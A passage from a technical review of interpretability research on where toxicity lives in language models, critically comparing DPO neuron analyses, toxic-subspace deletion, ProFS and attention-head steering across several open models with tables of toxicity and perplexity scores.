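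Neuron 14671 of layer 25 in Llama-3.1-8B illustrates the second row. It has an anti-toxic value vector, with f\*ck and sh\*t at the bottom of its vocabulary projection. Suppose its fixed score for f\*ck is −0.5 and its activation on some text is −3. The neuron then adds (−3) × (−0.5) = 1.5 to the word's score, which multiplies the word's odds against a word with a fixed score of zero by about 4.5. If training raises the activation to −1, the factor drops to about 1.6, so the word becomes less likely.

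The term "anti-toxic" is misleading for these neurons because many of their value vectors are toxic vectors with the sign reversed. Yang and colleagues multiplied the most anti-toxic vectors by −1 and examined the top tokens. For neuron 1882 of layer 10 in GPT-2-medium, these include "maniac", "thug" and f\*cking. For neuron 14693 of layer 14 in Mistral-7B, they include sh\*t, f\*ck and "piss". The fourth most anti-toxic vector in GPT-2-medium, neuron 301 of layer 15, has milder tokens when reversed, including "harmful", "worse", "unfavorable" and "disturbing".

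In GPT-2, a single neuron with an anti-toxic vector and a negative activation has little effect, because GELU never goes below about −0.17. If its fixed score for a swear word is −0.5, it can multiply that word's odds by at most 1.09. But such neurons make up 50.9% of the 57,501 neurons in GPT-2-medium whose push toward toxicity decreased, and neurons with toxic vectors and negative activations make up another 39.1%. In the three gated models, each of the four combinations of vector type and activation sign accounts for between 20% and 30%.

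### Design or chance?

Yang and colleagues present as a finding that DPO lowers the activations of toxic vectors and raises those of anti-toxic ones. This follows almost entirely from how they selected the neurons. If the value vectors stay the same, one that points toward toxicity can push less in that direction only if its activation falls, and one that points away can do so only if its activation rises.

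A more informative measure is the share of neurons whose push toward toxicity decreased, which was 58% in GPT-2-medium and 52% to 53% in the other three models. The remaining neurons pushed harder toward toxicity after DPO. Yang and colleagues also correlated each neuron's change in activation with its similarity to the probe, and the correlations were between 0.001 and 0.004 in all four models. They conclude that the activation shifts are largely random.

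If so, most of the neurons in the four groups are there by chance. When the activations of a hundred neurons shift at random, about half of the neurons will push less toward toxicity than before. DPO raises that number slightly, perhaps to 52, while the other 48 push more toward toxicity. If each neuron's push changes by one unit, the net reduction is 52 − 48 = 4 units, but the 52 favourable neurons alone give a reduction of 52 units, 13 times as much. Selecting the favourable neurons afterwards therefore produces a group that would reduce toxicity strongly even if training had only changed the activations at random.

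This bears on how to read the patching results for the groups. Yang and colleagues patched the first group to its activations after DPO, then added the others one at a time:

| Model | Unedited | Toxic, positive | + anti-toxic, negative | + toxic, negative | + anti-toxic, positive | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 0.545 | 0.407 | 0.216 | 0.194 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.465 | 0.391 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
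| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.502 | 0.307 | 0.238 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

Patching all four groups achieves 85% to 121% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Yang and colleagues note that the patch can exceed DPO's effect because it leaves out the neurons that work against the reduction.

The first two groups are the neurons whose push toward toxicity weakened. In GPT-2-medium, patching them reproduces 98% of DPO's reduction, compared with 23.9% for the 256 toxic neurons. DPO could therefore be said to work by quieting vectors that write toxicity, if these include some 33,000 vectors, with the reversed ones among them. The two groups reproduce about 62% of the reduction in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, but only 12% in Llama-3.1-8B, where most of the effect comes from neurons that already pushed away from toxicity.

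However, a group's contribution depends on which groups were already patched, and Yang and colleagues report only one order. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last group lowers the toxicity score by 0.113 and the first by 0.008, although all four groups are about the same size. That could mean that the last group matters most. It could also mean that the output under greedy decoding changes little after a small shift and much more after a large one, in which case whichever group came last might have appeared to matter most. Results from Mistral-7B suggest that the effects do not simply add up. Patching all of the roughly 70,000 neurons in its first group lowers toxicity by 0.005, but patching only the 256 neurons closest to the probe lowers it by 0.052.

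Patching all of a model's neurons at once, favourable and unfavourable, would test the claim more directly. If DPO works by changing activations in the MLP layers, that run should give a toxicity score close to DPO's without any selection of neurons. Yang and colleagues do not report such a run. When they patched the unfavourable neurons alone, toxicity rose in all four models, to 0.853 in GPT-2-medium and 0.536 in Llama-3.1-8B. This confirms that the push along the probe direction predicts at least the sign of the change in toxicity. It is weaker evidence about DPO, since a random disturbance sorted into two halves would produce the same result.

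### What freezing half the neurons does to the text

Freezing 256 neurons at their average activations interferes little with a model, but the four groups contain more than half of each model's neurons, and freezing that many may change the text in ways unrelated to DPO. In the main table, F1 fell from 0.193 to 0.170 in GPT-2-medium, where DPO had left it at 0.195, and by 0.012 to 0.018 in the other three models. A lower toxicity score could partly reflect less coherent text, and the paper includes no sample continuations from the patched models to check.

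The perplexity figures are hard to reconcile with the procedure. The four-group patch left log perplexity on Wikipedia text unchanged, at 3.08 in GPT-2-medium and 1.94 in Llama-3.1-8B, although freezing 58% of GPT-2-medium's neurons should noticeably hurt its predictions. Freezing the other 42%, the unfavourable neurons, raised perplexity from about 22 to more than 400. The description of the method doesn't explain why one set of neurons should matter so much for Wikipedia articles and the other not at all.

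The patch does not reproduce all of DPO's effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO doubled perplexity, while the patch left it unchanged. The patch also achieves only 85% of DPO's toxicity reduction in that model, even though it leaves out all the neurons that worked against the reduction. DPO also changes attention layers, value vectors and the output embedding, and the patch transfers none of these changes.

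### Changing activations by one percent

Yang and colleagues then tried to get DPO's effect without any training. They used only the sign of v · W and the original activation, which anyone with a probe can compute. The edit reduces positive activations of toxic vectors by 1% and makes their negative activations 1% more negative. For anti-toxic vectors it does the reverse. All four cases fit one formula:

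m′ = m − 0.01 × |m| × s

where s is +1 for a toxic value vector and −1 for an anti-toxic one. The change in a neuron's push is then always away from toxicity, by 1% of the push's size. They applied this to the 55% of neurons that ranked highest in similarity to the probe, because DPO had reduced the push of roughly half of all neurons.

A 1% change to each neuron's push can matter because most of the pushes cancel. In GPT-2-medium, 55% of the neurons is about 54,000. If their pushes were equal in size and random in sign, the total would typically be about 230 times a single push. The edit shifts every push by 1% in the same direction, which would change the total by about 540 times a single push, more than twice its original size.

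| Model | Toxicity, unedited | DPO | 1% edit | F1, unedited | DPO | 1% edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.125 | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

The edit reduced toxicity as much as DPO did in Llama-3.1-8B and more than DPO did in the other three models, with almost no change in perplexity. F1 fell by 5% in GPT-2-medium, about 9% in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, and 13% in Llama-3.1-8B, losses that Yang and colleagues call slight. DPO lowered F1 by at most 2%. The loss in Mistral-7B may also be 13%, because an appendix lists the unedited model's F1 as 0.231. Editing 80% of the neurons lowered toxicity to as low as 0.038 in Mistral-7B and 0.045 in Llama-3.1-8B, but it also lowered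 F1 further in every model.

These are large effects for a change of 1%, and two other results in Yang and colleagues' appendix do not fit the explanation that many small pushes add up. One edit changed activations by 5% instead of 1%, in half of the neurons instead of 55%. The total push should have been more than four times as strong, but toxicity fell less in every model, to 0.264 in Mistral-7B compared with 0.125 for the weaker edit. Another edit changed the 55% of neurons with the smallest activations, which have the least to contribute. In GPT-2-medium it lowered toxicity to 0.111, compared with 0.203 for the main version of the edit.

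The results would make more sense if the edit fixed the chosen neurons near their average activations instead of rescaling their activation on each token. The editing formula represents the original activation with the same symbol that the paper uses earlier for an average. If the edit does freeze the neurons, the 1% would hardly matter but the number of frozen neurons would, and freezing them would be expected to lower F1. This is a guess about the implementation. One could check it by freezing the same neurons at their unmodified averages and scoring the text, but Yang and colleagues do not report this control. Patching the unfavourable neurons showed that freezing alone doesn't always lower toxicity.

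### Relying on one direction

The groups and the edit both depend on a single toxicity probe trained on the last layer. The sign of v · W decides whether a value vector counts as toxic or anti-toxic, but for most vectors that sign means very little. A vector in a random direction typically has a cosine similarity to the probe of about ±0.03 in GPT-2-medium and ±0.016 in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on other comments would probably put many of these neurons in different groups, although the strongly toxic and strongly anti-toxic vectors should stay in theirs.

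Yang and colleagues also tracked how DPO changed each neuron's push along three separate toxic directions in GPT-2-medium. For 74.3% of the neurons, the push decreased along at least one direction and increased along another. Chance alone would give 75%, so the changes in most neurons probably had nothing to do with toxicity.

The exact direction seems to matter less for the edit than for the labels. In a second version, Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with the average output embedding of five swear words minus that of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". Editing 55% of the neurons reduced toxicity to 0.282 in GPT-2-medium, 0.318 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.250 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.239 in Mistral-7B. Each result is a little worse than DPO's, and perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 7.0 to 9.4. Ten words, without any labelled comments, were therefore enough to achieve most of DPO's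 reduction. This suggests that much of what Detoxify stops detecting after the edit is swearing, so the lower scores are weak evidence of how the edit affects contempt or threats in ordinary words.

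## Is toxicity concentrated in a few vectors?

The claim that toxicity is concentrated in a few value vectors can mean that those vectors are sufficient to make a model write toxic text, or that they are necessary for it to do so. There is good evidence that a few vectors are sufficient. The evidence that they are necessary is mixed, and it is poor in GPT-2-medium, the most studied model. There is stronger evidence of necessity for a handful of directions that thousands of neurons write along.

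### Causing toxicity and being needed for it

In the three-word example, the scores were 2 for "work", 1 for "trash" and 0 for "art". If two neurons each add 2 to the score of "trash", its score rises to 5 and its probability to 0.95. If one neuron's activation then grows tenfold, the model writes "trash" almost every time. Silencing that neuron instead leaves "trash" with a score of 3 and a probability of 0.71, so the other neuron alone is enough to keep it the model's first choice. Silencing both neurons lowers the probability to 0.24.

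Amplification would make either neuron look decisive, because it measures the effect a neuron can have when its activation is increased, not whether other neurons would produce the same effect without it. Only removing a neuron can show whether it is needed. But removal can also damage the model so badly that it writes nonsense, which classifiers score as harmless. A drop in toxicity is therefore good evidence that a neuron is needed only if the text stays sensible and removing random parts of the same size does not cause a similar drop.

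| Experiment | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifying neurons | tenfold activations in GPT-2-medium and Qwen3 | the neurons are enough to cause toxicity |
| Subtracting a vector or adding an offset | neuron 770 in GPT-2-medium, 36 neurons in mGPT | the direction controls toxic words, whichever component writes it |
| Silencing neurons | the 500 closest to the probe | toxicity needs those neurons while the others stay intact |
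| Patching in activations after DPO | 256 neurons in four models | DPO relies on those neurons |
| Deleting a direction from many value vectors | four directions in GPT-2-medium | toxicity needs those neurons to write along that direction |

### A few vectors or pathways

The best evidence that toxicity depends on a small set of units comes from Suau and colleagues, who selected "expert" neurons based on when they fire. Silencing the top experts cut the toxicity score by 73% in Mistral-7B and 65% in Llama-2-7b, but by only 2% to 13% in the other five models they tested.

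Part of the large effect may not come from single neurons, because the units considered include the entries of each MLP layer's output. Silencing one of those is closer to deleting a direction than to silencing a neuron. Knowing how many of the silenced experts in Mistral-7B were output entries would help to determine how much of the effect came from each kind of unit.

The evidence for concentration is weaker for vectors chosen by what they write to the residual stream. Silencing the 500 vectors closest to the toxicity probe in GPT-2-medium lowered the toxicity score by about 17%. Beniwal and Singh, who edited a few whole layers, call toxicity localized in their conclusion but dispersed in their list of findings.

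### A few directions that many neurons share

A neuron can write only along its own value vector, but many value vectors can point partly the same way. Toxicity could therefore depend on a few directions without depending on any small set of neurons. Duan and colleagues argued for this in 2025 and extended it to newer models in a 2026 follow-up. They use the term "global toxic subspace" for all the vectors that can be made by adding multiples of these directions.

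To find it, they use 500 pairs of sentences, each with one toxic and one non-toxic sentence. For each pair, they subtract a layer's average MLP output on the non-toxic sentence from its average output on the toxic one. The differences form a 500-row table for each layer. They center each table, apply singular value decomposition, and keep the top few directions from every layer as candidates.

Neither paper explains what the centering subtracts. If it subtracts the average row, it removes whatever difference all 500 pairs have in common, which is where a single shared toxic direction would show up. The remaining directions would describe how the difference varies from pair to pair, for example between sexual obscenities and insults.

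Many candidates have nothing to do with toxicity. Duan and colleagues keep only those whose bad-word score, described earlier, exceeds

threshold = μ + a × σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, and a is between 1 and 4 depending on the model. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions within the kept set, and they retain as many as it takes to cover 70% to 80% of its variation. This leaves 4 directions in GPT-2-medium, 7 in Llama-3.1-8B, 14 in Qwen3-14B and 45 in Mistral-7B, at most 1.1% of the residual stream's dimensions.

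They take this as evidence that toxicity occupies a small region of the model's internal state. But the numbers are small partly because the procedure uses a strict threshold, which selects few directions. Among the three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters in the 2025 paper, the number of directions rises as the threshold loosens, from 5 in GPT-J (a = 4) to 21 in OPT-6.7B (a = 2) and 45 in Mistral-7B (a = 1).

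The last step, the projection described earlier, removes each value vector's components along these directions. In GPT-2-medium, the projection is applied to layers 13 to 24, which contain 49,152 value vectors. Unlike subtraction, it can reduce a layer's push along a direction to zero but can't reverse it, so it is a reasonable test of whether toxicity requires the MLP layers to write along these directions.

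### The earlier method, layer by layer

Uppaal and four co-authors had already deleted toxic directions from MLP weights in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (2025). Their method, ProFS, also compares toxic and non-toxic sentences and applies singular value decomposition, but it finds a separate set of directions for each layer and deletes only those from that layer. Duan and colleagues reran it with 2 directions per layer in GPT-2-medium and 10 in most larger models. ProFS left less toxicity than DPO in eight of the nine models in the table below, so much of the gain from deleting directions does not require a subspace shared by all layers.

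Duan and colleagues object that a single layer often gives a poor estimate of the toxic directions. They adapt the statistical model behind ProFS, which splits a layer's output on a pair of sentences into parts:

toxic sentence: a₁μ + αBf + context + noise₁

non-toxic sentence: a₂μ + context + noise₂

In this formula, μ is a component that common words share, B contains the toxic directions, and f measures how strongly each occurs in the sentence. The 2026 paper adds α, the layer's capacity to express toxicity. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the context and leaves αBf, some noise and a little of μ. If α is close to zero, the difference is mostly noise, and the decomposition returns directions that have little to do with toxicity.

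The evidence comes from the top tokens of each layer's main direction. In Qwen3-0.6B-Base, these tokens are almost all obscenities in layers 21 and 22. In layer 7, obscenities are mixed with "kidding" and "yum". The top tokens include "ratified" and "municip" in layer 12, and "Conference" and "Broadcasting" in the last layer. The GPT-2-medium directions described earlier show a similar pattern.

The five directions with the highest bad-word scores in GPT-2-medium come from layers 14, 15, 18, 20 and 21, and their pairwise cosine similarities are close to 1. In Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the toxic directions in layers 20 and 21 are nearly identical, but those in other layers are less similar. Duan and colleagues conclude that the model has several distinct toxic directions.

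Another of their arguments for sharing is much weaker. They took the average internal state at the first and last layers on 1,000 harmless Wikipedia sentences, added 100 times a toxic direction from a middle layer, and projected the result onto the vocabulary. Obscenities replaced the harmless tokens at the top. But the projection simply adds the two parts:

e(w) · (x + 100 d) = e(w) · x + 100 × (e(w) · d)

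With a large enough multiplier, the second term determines the ranking regardless of x, so a direction for vegetables would rank vegetable words highest at every layer. The result concerns the output embedding and does not show that the layers use the direction.

### What deleting the directions achieves

The table gives average Detoxify scores for the first ten tokens on the challenge prompts. The first four models are from the 2025 paper and the other five are from the 2026 paper.

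| Model | Unedited | DPO | ProFS | Shared subspace deleted | Perplexity, unedited → shared subspace deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 0.480 | 0.363 | 0.268 | 0.208 | 29.7 → 32.3 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.453 | 0.437 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 13.2 → 14.5 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.465 | 0.453 | 0.435 | 0.352 | 14.7 → 14.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.425 | 0.364 | 0.304 | 0.271 | 7.5 → 8.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.471 | 0.368 | 0.277 | 0.262 | 11.9 → 14.0 |
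| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.452 | 0.392 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 10.6 → 11.4 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 0.469 | 0.292 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 9.7 → 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.275 | 0.296 | 0.245 | 9.7 → 11.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 | 0.291 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 15.8 → 17.4 |

In GPT-2-medium, deleting four directions reduced the toxicity score by 57%, more than three times the reduction from silencing 500 neurons with the same prompts and classifier. This is the best evidence that toxicity depends much more on a few directions than on a few neurons. In the other models, the reduction ranges from 24% in OPT-6.7B to 54% in Qwen3-14B-Base, so a good deal of toxicity remains in every model. It could come from attention, the unedited early layers, or toxic text that doesn't depend on the deleted directions.

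Duan and colleagues also ran the control that the silencing experiments lacked. They deleted random subspaces of the same size, perpendicular to the toxic one. Toxicity hardly changed (0.462 in Qwen3-8B-Base, 0.413 in Llama-3.1-8B), so the reduction depends on which directions they delete. However, deleting random subspaces raised perplexity in Qwen3-8B-Base to 13.8, compared with 11.4 for deleting the toxic one. This is odd because eight random directions out of 4,096 should contain about 0.2% of a layer's output.

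The comparison with DPO makes the subspace method look better than it should. Duan and colleagues' DPO training cut Mistral-7B's toxicity score by only 14%, while Yang and colleagues' cut it by 62%, also measured with Detoxify on the challenge prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B the cuts were 36% and 51%. Deleting the subspace cut the score by 36% in Mistral-7B and 43% in Llama-3.1-8B, so a more thorough DPO run would probably cut it further. The subspace method does need less data (500 pairs instead of 2,000) and no training.

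The two papers are inconsistent in places. The top tokens listed for OPT-6.7B's two main directions in the 2025 paper appear in the same order under Llama-3.1-8B in the 2026 paper, and those listed for Mistral-7B appear under Gemma-2-9B. Different models are very unlikely to produce identical lists, so at least one paper probably contains a copying error. The DPO score for GPT-J is also 0.437 in the 2025 paper but 0.367 in the 2026 paper, although its perplexity is 13.96 in both.

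Yang and colleagues found that most of GPT-2-medium's value vectors point along one of its top three toxic directions and against another. As noted earlier, chance alone would produce this, so it is weak evidence against a toxic subspace. Even if chance didn't explain it, it would mostly be a problem for labelling whole vectors as toxic or harmless. Deleting a subspace doesn't require such labels, because it removes a vector's component along each direction, whether that component is positive or negative. It also doesn't matter if two analyses disagree about which direction comes second, as long as their directions span the same subspace.

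### Most of the neurons

Yang and colleagues conclude that toxicity reduction is spread over most MLP neurons, since the 256 most toxic ones account for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. They report that most neurons' activations shift by an average of 0.66% in Llama-3.1-8B and up to 16.7% in Mistral-7B. In each layer, some neurons push less toward toxicity after training and others push more, and the two totals nearly cancel. The remaining difference is negligible in about the first ten layers and grows in later ones. They measured these effects with a probe trained on the last layer, which may understate what early layers contribute.

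These results concern how one training method, DPO, lowers toxicity. A model could produce toxic words with a few neurons and still learn to avoid them by adjusting thousands of others slightly. The wide spread of DPO's changes is therefore weak evidence about where toxicity comes from. The four neuron groups that reproduce most of DPO's effect don't show where it comes from either, because Yang and colleagues selected them for pushing away from toxicity.

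Still, a spread over most neurons fits well with the subspace account. Yang and colleagues add up the contributions of all neurons along one toxic direction, while Duan and colleagues delete four directions from half the neurons in GPT-2-medium. On both accounts, toxicity involves many small contributions along a few directions. They conflict mainly with the view that a few dozen or a few hundred neurons produce most of the toxicity.

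### Attention heads

All the experiments above edit MLP layers. The attention part of a layer consists of heads, each of which gathers information from earlier tokens and adds its own vector to the residual stream. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads responsible for toxic text in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and roughly 1,000 heads each.

They rank heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS. For a feature that can be present or absent, it is

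PNS = P(toxic if the feature were present, and not toxic if it were absent)

Nobody can observe both cases for the same text, so they estimate a lower bound from ordinary data. For each head, they fit a linear model that predicts whether a text is toxic from the head's output and from 32 numbers summarising the context that the heads share. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and reconstruct it, supplies the 32 numbers. Let pᵢ be the head's contribution to the prediction for text i, and qᵢ the contribution of the shared context, both measured from their averages. The head's score is the sum over all texts of

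pᵢ² + 2pᵢqᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)² − qᵢ²

divided by twice the linear model's error variance. The right-hand side shows what the score measures, which is how much more the prediction varies with the head than with the shared context alone.

The score therefore still measures prediction. It estimates a causal effect only if the 32 numbers capture everything that influences both the head and the label. The label also seems to describe the text the model reads, so a high score may indicate a head that detects toxicity, as with AurA's expert neurons. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully identified the causes, but cite a removal experiment as support.

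In that experiment, they set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads in Llama-3-8B to zero. Removing 36 heads, about 3.5% of the total, lowered the toxicity score by 16%, from 0.250 to 0.209. Perplexity rose from 13.0 to 16.1, which they describe as near the baseline. Removing 36 heads chosen by how accurately a probe could classify toxicity from their outputs lowered the score by only 4% and raised perplexity to 30.5. The PNS ranking is clearly better than the probe ranking here, but without a result for random heads, it is hard to tell how much of the 16% comes from general damage to the model.

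Steering the heads reduced toxicity more than removing them did. During generation, Wang and colleagues add to each chosen head's output a multiple of the average difference between its outputs on non-toxic and toxic versions of a sentence. The standard version of this technique, inference-time intervention, chooses heads by probe accuracy. Choosing them by PNS instead gave toxicity scores 0.011 to 0.053 lower across all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The abstract reports the largest gap as "5.34%", meaning 5.34 points on a 100-point scale, not a relative reduction.

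Steering lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 51.4% to 46.7% at the main setting. Stronger steering of 72 heads cut its toxicity on one dataset to 0.011, but an automatic judge then rated its fluency at 0.45 out of 2. Two authors also rated 60 outputs per method without knowing which method had produced them. Their average toxicity rating was 0.240 for the unedited model and 0.184 with steering of the PNS-chosen heads, a difference of three or four outputs.

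The heads matter, but probably no more than the MLP neurons. Removing 36 heads had about the same relative effect as silencing 500 neurons in GPT-2-medium, although the models and prompts differ. Heads also supply information to later MLP layers, so removing a head may lower toxicity by keeping toxic value vectors inactive. When Beniwal and Singh edited attention weights alone, the share of texts PolyGuard classified as unsafe rose by 4.6 points in TinyLlama and 3.6 in Llama-3.2-3B. Editing MLP layers instead lowered it by 6.4 and 5.6 points.

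### Why silencing the top vectors removes so little

The explanation with the most support is redundancy, meaning that many other value vectors write partly along the same directions. Suppose the 500 silenced neurons in GPT-2-medium have a cosine similarity of 0.2 to a toxic direction, and the other 97,804 point in random directions, with a typical similarity of 0.03. Suppose also that all value vectors have the same length and all activations the same size, with random signs. The total push along the toxic direction is then typically

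√(500 × 0.2² + 97,804 × 0.03125²) ≈ 10.7

times one neuron's full contribution. Silencing the 500 lowers it to 9.8, a drop of only 9%. If the 500 had all fired positively at once, they would have added 100 by themselves, and silencing them would have removed most of the push. The outcome therefore depends on whether toxic neurons fire together on toxic prompts, and the small measured drops suggest that they mostly don't.

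Comparing silencing with subspace deletion in GPT-2-medium partly tests whether toxicity is redundantly encoded. If the top 500 neurons supplied nearly all of the toxic contribution, deleting the toxic directions from the other neurons' vectors should have reduced toxicity only a little further, but it reduced it a lot. Duan and colleagues also claim that harmless vectors recombine to rebuild toxic content after the toxic ones are gone. They infer this from the small drop in toxicity after silencing and did not measure what the remaining neurons wrote before and after. Reversed vectors in gated models, and toxic vectors whose neurons have slightly negative activations, could also explain part of the small drop.

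Another proposal is that concepts share neurons. A model may represent far more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each, so that toxicity is only a small part of what any one neuron represents. Some toxic neurons do promote unrelated words, like the Llama-3.1-8B neuron that promotes both swear words and "allocator". Experiments on sharing mostly concern other concepts, though. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* studied 14 classes of text and found that weakening the neurons for one class also hurt performance on the others. Sharing explains well why silencing toxic neurons damages other abilities. It explains the small drop in toxicity only if toxicity is spread thinly over many shared neurons, which is again a form of redundancy.

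Later layers may also compensate for what an edit removes. Researchers have observed this on other tasks, such as recalling facts, where later components partly make up for a missing attention layer or head. It seems plausible for toxicity too, because later neurons take the changed residual stream as input, so their activations change. But this remains an inference, because none of the toxicity studies discussed here recorded later activations before and after silencing. Subspace deletion is less vulnerable to compensation, because later edited layers can't write along the deleted directions either.

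### Swear words, implicit insults and model size

Most of the evidence that toxicity lies in a few directions concerns obscenities. Duan and colleagues keep only directions whose top tokens appear on a bad-word list, so the resulting subspace necessarily represents profanity. In most models, the first direction promotes swear words and the second promotes sexual terms, sometimes along with "males" and "Females". They note that another signal, such as one for implicit bias, could replace the word list, but they report no results using such a signal.

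In one of their sample outputs, Qwen3-8B-Base continued "I'm sick of all the politically correct" with "crap" and a complaint about people who think they are better than everyone else. The edited model wrote "language" and complained about people who are afraid of offending someone. The attitude is much the same, but the Detoxify score fell from 0.955 to 0.091. Another prompt ends partway through a woman's statement that someone "shoved his hand". Unedited Llama-3.1-8B continued it as a report of sexual assault, while the edited model described a man going through her bag. This change lowers the score but would be a serious error in a model used to summarise court cases.

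Attention heads may matter relatively more for implicit toxicity. Wang and colleagues tested their method on versions of ToxiGen and Implicit Hate, which contain hateful statements that often use no offensive words, and on ParaDetox, whose sentences are more openly rude. The reductions below are calculated from their scores.

| Model | ToxiGen | Implicit Hate | ParaDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27% | 28% | 23% |
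| Vicuna-7B | 22% | 32% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% | 18% | 20% |
| Qwen-7B | 40% | 49% | 16% |

In three of the four models, the reduction was larger on both implicit datasets than on ParaDetox. Perhaps heads have more influence on what a sentence claims about a group of people, and MLP vectors on which words it uses. That would fit the steep rise of "sh\*t" at MLP layers that Lee and colleagues saw in GPT-2-medium. But the evidence is thin, because none of these studies edited both heads and value vectors on the same prompts, and Detoxify is least reliable where toxicity is implicit.

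There is no clear trend with model size. Deleting the subspace removed 44% of the score in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and 54% in the 14-billion-parameter one. This is weak evidence for Duan and colleagues' suggestion that toxic directions become more distinct in larger models. Among Yang and colleagues' models, 256 toxic neurons account for the smallest share of DPO's effect in Gemma-2-2B, the second-smallest model. Head steering had almost no effect in Vicuna-13B, where four settings scored between 0.204 and 0.215 and the unedited model scored 0.213. Wang and colleagues nevertheless cite this test as confirmation that their method works in larger models. AurA also worked less well in the larger model of each family. In most of these comparisons, the models differ in architecture and training data as well as size, and none has more than 40 billion parameters.
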